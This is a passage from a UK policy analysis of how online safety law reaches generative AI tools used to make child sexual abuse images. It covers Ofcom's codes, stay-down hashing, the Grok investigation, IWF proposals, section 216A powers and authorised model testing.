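Ofcom can also update the codes. When it announced the 2025 proposals, its online safety director, Oliver Griffiths, said that "technology and harms are constantly evolving" and that Ofcom was always looking for improvements. But this update will have taken at least 20 months, and AI changes quickly.

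In 2024 the IWF proposed that the code itself should require providers to act on identified risks it doesn't cover. This proposal was narrower and easier to defend. Companies would still know what was required of them for risks Ofcom had already dealt with, but they couldn't ignore a new risk while they waited for the next code. They would face some uncertainty about what counts as enough only for those new risks.

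### Making removed images stay down

The charities also asked for a "stay-down" rule in the Act. Once a service had removed a piece of illegal content, it would have to remove any further copies automatically. Services could do this for images by hashing whatever they remove. Ofcom's guidance already allows file-sharing sites to add such hashes to their lists after proper checks, but the proposal would make this a legal duty and extend it to illegal content in general.

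The case for the rule is strong for CSAM. An abuse image is illegal whoever posts it, so a second moderator rarely has anything new to decide, and victims would not have to depend on somebody reporting each copy. Context matters more for other content. For example, a news report can lawfully show a clip from a terrorist video that may be illegal as propaganda.

A stay-down rule would also repeat a classifier's mistakes. If the classifier wrongly flags a family photograph and the company adds its hash to the list without checking, the system will remove that photograph every time someone posts it. A person therefore needs to confirm each image before its hash goes on the list. Even then, the rule would not stop newly generated images.

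## Which generative AI services the law covers

Hash matching and classifiers deal with images that already exist. To stop an AI tool from making such images, the law has to regulate the tool, but the Online Safety Act covers only some AI tools. The Act has no separate category for generative AI (systems that produce text, images, audio or video in response to a prompt), so it covers a chatbot or image generator only if the tool fits a category written for another kind of service. This gap affects a widely used technology. Ofcom's *Eight in 10 UK children now using AI chatbots* (2026) reports that two-thirds of adults use chatbots too.

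### Three ways into the Act

Ofcom explained how it reads the Act in Ofcom's *Open letter to UK online service providers regarding Generative AI and chatbots* (2024). It wrote the letter after users of one platform had built chatbots imitating real children who had died. An AI tool can come under the Act as:

- **a user-to-user service**, if people can share what the tool generates with other users;
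- **a search service**, if it lets people search more than one website or database;
- **a provider of pornographic content**, if it can generate pornography.

Services in the first two categories must assess and reduce the risk of illegal content. Those in the third must use highly effective age checks, which keep children away from a pornography generator but don't stop an adult from making CSAM with it.

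| AI tool | Does the Act cover it? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Image generator inside a social network | Yes | Users can share the images with each other |
| Library of user-made chatbots | Yes | Users make the chatbots available to others, and whatever those chatbots produce counts as user-generated content |
| Chatbot that searches the web | Yes, for what it finds | It searches more than one site, but images it creates without searching are generally outside the Act |
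| Closed one-to-one chatbot | Only if it can generate pornography, and then only for age checks | Users can't share content on it, and it doesn't search |
| Model downloaded and run on a private computer | No | Nobody is providing an online service when the user runs it |

The first four answers come from the letter, Ofcom's *AI chatbots and online regulation* (2025) and a February 2026 statement. Ofcom doesn't discuss downloaded models in any of them, but all three categories describe services that somebody provides online. A website where users upload models for others to download could itself be a user-to-user service, but its duties would concern what is on the site, not what people do with a model at home.

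These distinctions have little to do with how dangerous a service is. Suppose a company's own chatbot and a chatbot that a user built for a public library of chatbots produce the same illegal image. The Act treats the image from the user's chatbot as user-generated content, but generally doesn't cover the one from the company's chatbot unless users can share it on the service. A company can bring its chatbot under the Act by adding group chat, or take it out by removing group chat, without changing what the model can generate.

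Making CSAM is a criminal offence whichever tool a person uses, but only some of the companies behind these tools have a duty to prevent it.

### The Grok investigation

Grok is a chatbot from xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. People can use it inside X, Musk's social network, or as a separate service. In early January 2026, reports emerged that people were using the Grok account on X to create and share sexualised images of real people, including children. Ofcom contacted X on 5 January and opened a formal investigation on 12 January. Three days later, X said it had taken measures to stop the account from creating intimate images of people (Ofcom, 2026).

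X is a user-to-user service, so Ofcom could examine whether it had met its illegal content duties when these images spread. But on 3 February Ofcom (2026) said it was "currently unable to investigate the creation of illegal images" on the separate Grok service because of how the Act applies to chatbots. For that service, it could only consider whether xAI was complying with the rules on age checks for pornography.

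The Information Commissioner's Office opened its own investigation the same day, covering both X and xAI. It is examining whether they used personal data lawfully and whether Grok had adequate safeguards against harmful manipulated images. Data protection law can therefore apply to the separate service where the Online Safety Act can't. But it protects people's data, so it is likely to be less useful when an AI-made image shows a child who doesn't exist.

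Ofcom narrowed its investigation of X on 14 October. It had found that some accounts without a verified age could still see pornography on X under certain conditions, and X changed its systems in response. Ofcom then stopped investigating whether X had met its duties to protect children from harmful content, without reaching a decision, according to its *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026). It is concentrating on illegal content, including CSAM and intimate images shared without consent.

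The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026), citing Reuters, reported that Grok was still generating sexualised images of people even when users said the subjects hadn't consented. If so, X's early measures were incomplete.

In early December the investigation was still open, almost 11 months after it began. Ofcom had not announced a provisional finding that X broke the law, but had promised an update before the end of the year. It can fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of its qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. In the most serious cases of continuing non-compliance, it can also ask a court to order the site blocked in the UK.

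The case may show how much a social network must do before it adds an image generator, but it can't establish such a duty for the separate Grok service because Ofcom has no power to enforce one there.

### The IWF's findings and requests

The IWF has less evidence on chatbots than on AI images generally. In its May 2026 submission to the government, the IWF described 17 reports of AI-made CSAM that it had acted on over two months of 2025, all from one chatbot website. Most of the images were in the least severe legal category. Analysts later found other chatbot pages that displayed illegal images of known victims.

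Seventeen reports is a tiny number compared with the 311,610 of all kinds that the IWF confirmed in 2025. The images were also displayed on the site, which doesn't prove that its chatbots generated them. The IWF couldn't check whether chatbots were generating CSAM because testing them was "beyond our current legal remit". The lack of stronger evidence is therefore partly a result of the law and doesn't show that chatbots are safe.

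Under the Act's categories, the illegal content duties apply to the site if users created its characters for each other, but they might not apply if the company created all the characters and users couldn't share anything.

The IWF had asked for controls on AI models well before this, in October 2023. It wanted checks on the data that companies use to train models, scrutiny of open models (which anybody can download and run) before release, and the removal of harmful models from search results. Checking training data can remove illegal images before a model learns from them, but only testing the finished model can show what it will produce. Removing harmful models from search results makes them harder to find after release. The Act already covers search engines, so this last request probably needs the least new law.

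In May 2026 the IWF and allied charities asked the government to bring all chatbots under the Act, including companion services, which simulate a friend or partner. The IWF also supported minimum ages for chatbots and limits on some of their features, but it objected to making age limits the main solution because the risk of harm doesn't end at 16. Age limits also don't stop adults from using these tools to make CSAM.

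The charity acknowledged that chatbots have benefits. Young people had told a parliamentary group, for which the IWF provides the secretariat, that chatbots helped them learn and ask questions they might not put to a teacher. These benefits are a reason to regulate dangerous features rather than ban children from using chatbots altogether.

### What the Crime and Policing Act changed

The Crime and Policing Act 2026 became law on 29 April. Section 248 adds section 216A to the Online Safety Act, and this new section lets the Secretary of State extend that Act to more AI services. The minister can use this power to reduce the risk of harm from illegal AI-generated content, or from people using AI services to commit or facilitate priority offences such as child sexual abuse.

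Section 216A defines an AI service as any internet service that can generate AI content, even if that is a small part of what it does. Regulations could give these services the same illegal content duties as social networks or search engines and require them to report CSAM. The regulations could also let Ofcom write codes for AI services, fine them and send them notices similar to a Technology Notice.

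This power has been in force since the Act passed, but chatbots have no new duties under it until a minister makes regulations and both Houses of Parliament approve them. Section 249 requires the government to report its progress to Parliament by 31 December 2026, unless it lays draft regulations first. The government does not appear to have published a draft by early December, so the answers in the table were still correct then.

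The Crime and Policing Act also makes it an offence to make or adapt a "thing" for use in creating CSAM, or to possess, supply or offer to supply one. A "thing" includes a computer program, electronic information and a service, so the offence can cover an AI model, whether someone downloads it or uses it online. The maximum sentence is five years in prison. Company directors and managers are liable too if they consented to the offence or connived in it.

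The law provides a defence for people who didn't know what they had and had no cause to suspect it, and another for work to prevent or investigate crime. A website that unknowingly stores such a tool for a user does not commit the offence if it removes the tool promptly on finding out. The offence also applies to British citizens and companies acting abroad. The versions for England and Wales and for Northern Ireland include some non-photographic images, but the Scottish version does not.

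This offence did not take effect when the Act passed, and as of August 2026 the government had not set a start date. Until it takes effect, prosecutors have to rely on older offences, such as those covering the images a tool produces.

### Authorised testing

Developers can't easily check whether their safeguards stop a model from producing CSAM, because if the safeguards fail during a test, the tester has made an illegal image.

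On 12 November 2025, the government proposed new clauses on testing AI models for CSAM, extreme pornography and intimate images made without consent (Hanson, 2025, *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies detailing government amendments*). The bill already allowed ministers to authorise tests for investigating CSAM generators. According to a government memorandum published by the UK Parliament, the new clauses would also allow regulations to give authorised testers a defence to the relevant offences.

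In DSIT's *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source* (2025), ministers named AI developers and charities such as the IWF as possible testers. There is no sign that the IWF has become one. In May 2026, after the Act had passed, the IWF said that testing chatbots was outside its legal remit, and the government does not appear to have announced any authorised testers since.

As announced, the scheme also permits tests but does not require them, so careless developers can decline to test. Careful developers will welcome the legal protection, but the BBC's *UK seeking to curb AI child sex abuse imagery with tougher testing* reported that some campaigners thought the government needed to do more.

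### Objections and replies

Section 216A lets a minister amend an Act of Parliament through regulations, which British lawyers call a Henry VIII power. MPs and peers can approve or reject the regulations but can't change them. Lorna Woods, a law professor at Essex University who advises the Online Safety Act Network, told Tech Policy Press that the government's proposals amounted to introducing "a third of the Online Safety Act" in this way (*UK seeks more powers under Online Safety Act to tackle AI harms*).

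The UK government accepts the label. In its *Delegated powers memorandum* (2026), it replied that Parliament would still have to vote, that the power was limited to illegal content and priority offences, and that any new duties would resemble existing ones. It also said that it needed to consult before it could know which duties would work, and that it didn't want to wait for another bill.

The limit on purpose is a real safeguard, since a minister couldn't use section 216A to regulate chatbot conversations merely for being unpleasant. The argument from lack of evidence is weaker, because Ofcom had set out how the Act applied to chatbots in November 2024, 16 months before the government proposed this power. That left time to consult and put at least the main duties in the bill. The power hasn't produced quick results either, as the government has made no regulations under it seven months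 after it came into force.

Businesses worry instead about how many services the definition includes. *AI chatbots facing tighter rules under new laws*, a briefing by the law firm Stephenson Harwood, points out that the power applies to any internet service capable of producing AI content. That would include a shop's customer service chatbot that writes only text. Penalties can reach 10% of global revenue.

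Regulations under section 216A can exempt certain kinds of service, set thresholds and apply different rules to different functions, so a minister could cover image generators and exempt a shop's chatbot. The government has yet to write these regulations, and they will determine whether the burden is reasonable.

Open models are harder to regulate. Once a developer has released one, it can't recall the copies, see what people make with them or stop others from altering them. Duties to detect and remove illegal images suit companies that run online services, but a developer that only releases a model has no service to monitor. The IWF's proposal to examine open models before release suits the problem better, because the developer still has control at that point.

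Such checks would take time and money, which large companies could spare more easily than university researchers or small firms. The checks would also be excessive for a model that only translates text. Limiting the requirement to models that can generate realistic images of people would avoid much of this burden. The new criminal offence is already narrower. As worded, it applies to tools made or adapted for creating CSAM, so releasing a general-purpose model isn't a crime merely because somebody later misuses it.

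British law also has limited reach over tools based abroad. Regulations under section 216A can cover foreign services with links to the UK. According to the government's memorandum, a service has such links if people in the UK can use it and there are reasonable grounds to believe that it poses a material risk of significant harm to them. Enforcing the rules may be harder. A foreign image generator could block British users, as several file-sharing sites did, and people elsewhere could still use it to make images of British children.

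No regulator can supervise a model that runs on a private computer and isn't connected to any service. Once in force, the new offence will partly address this by allowing police to seek a prosecution for possessing a tool made to produce CSAM, even if they find no images. Prosecutors will still have to prove that somebody made or adapted the tool for that purpose, which may be difficult when the software also has lawful uses.
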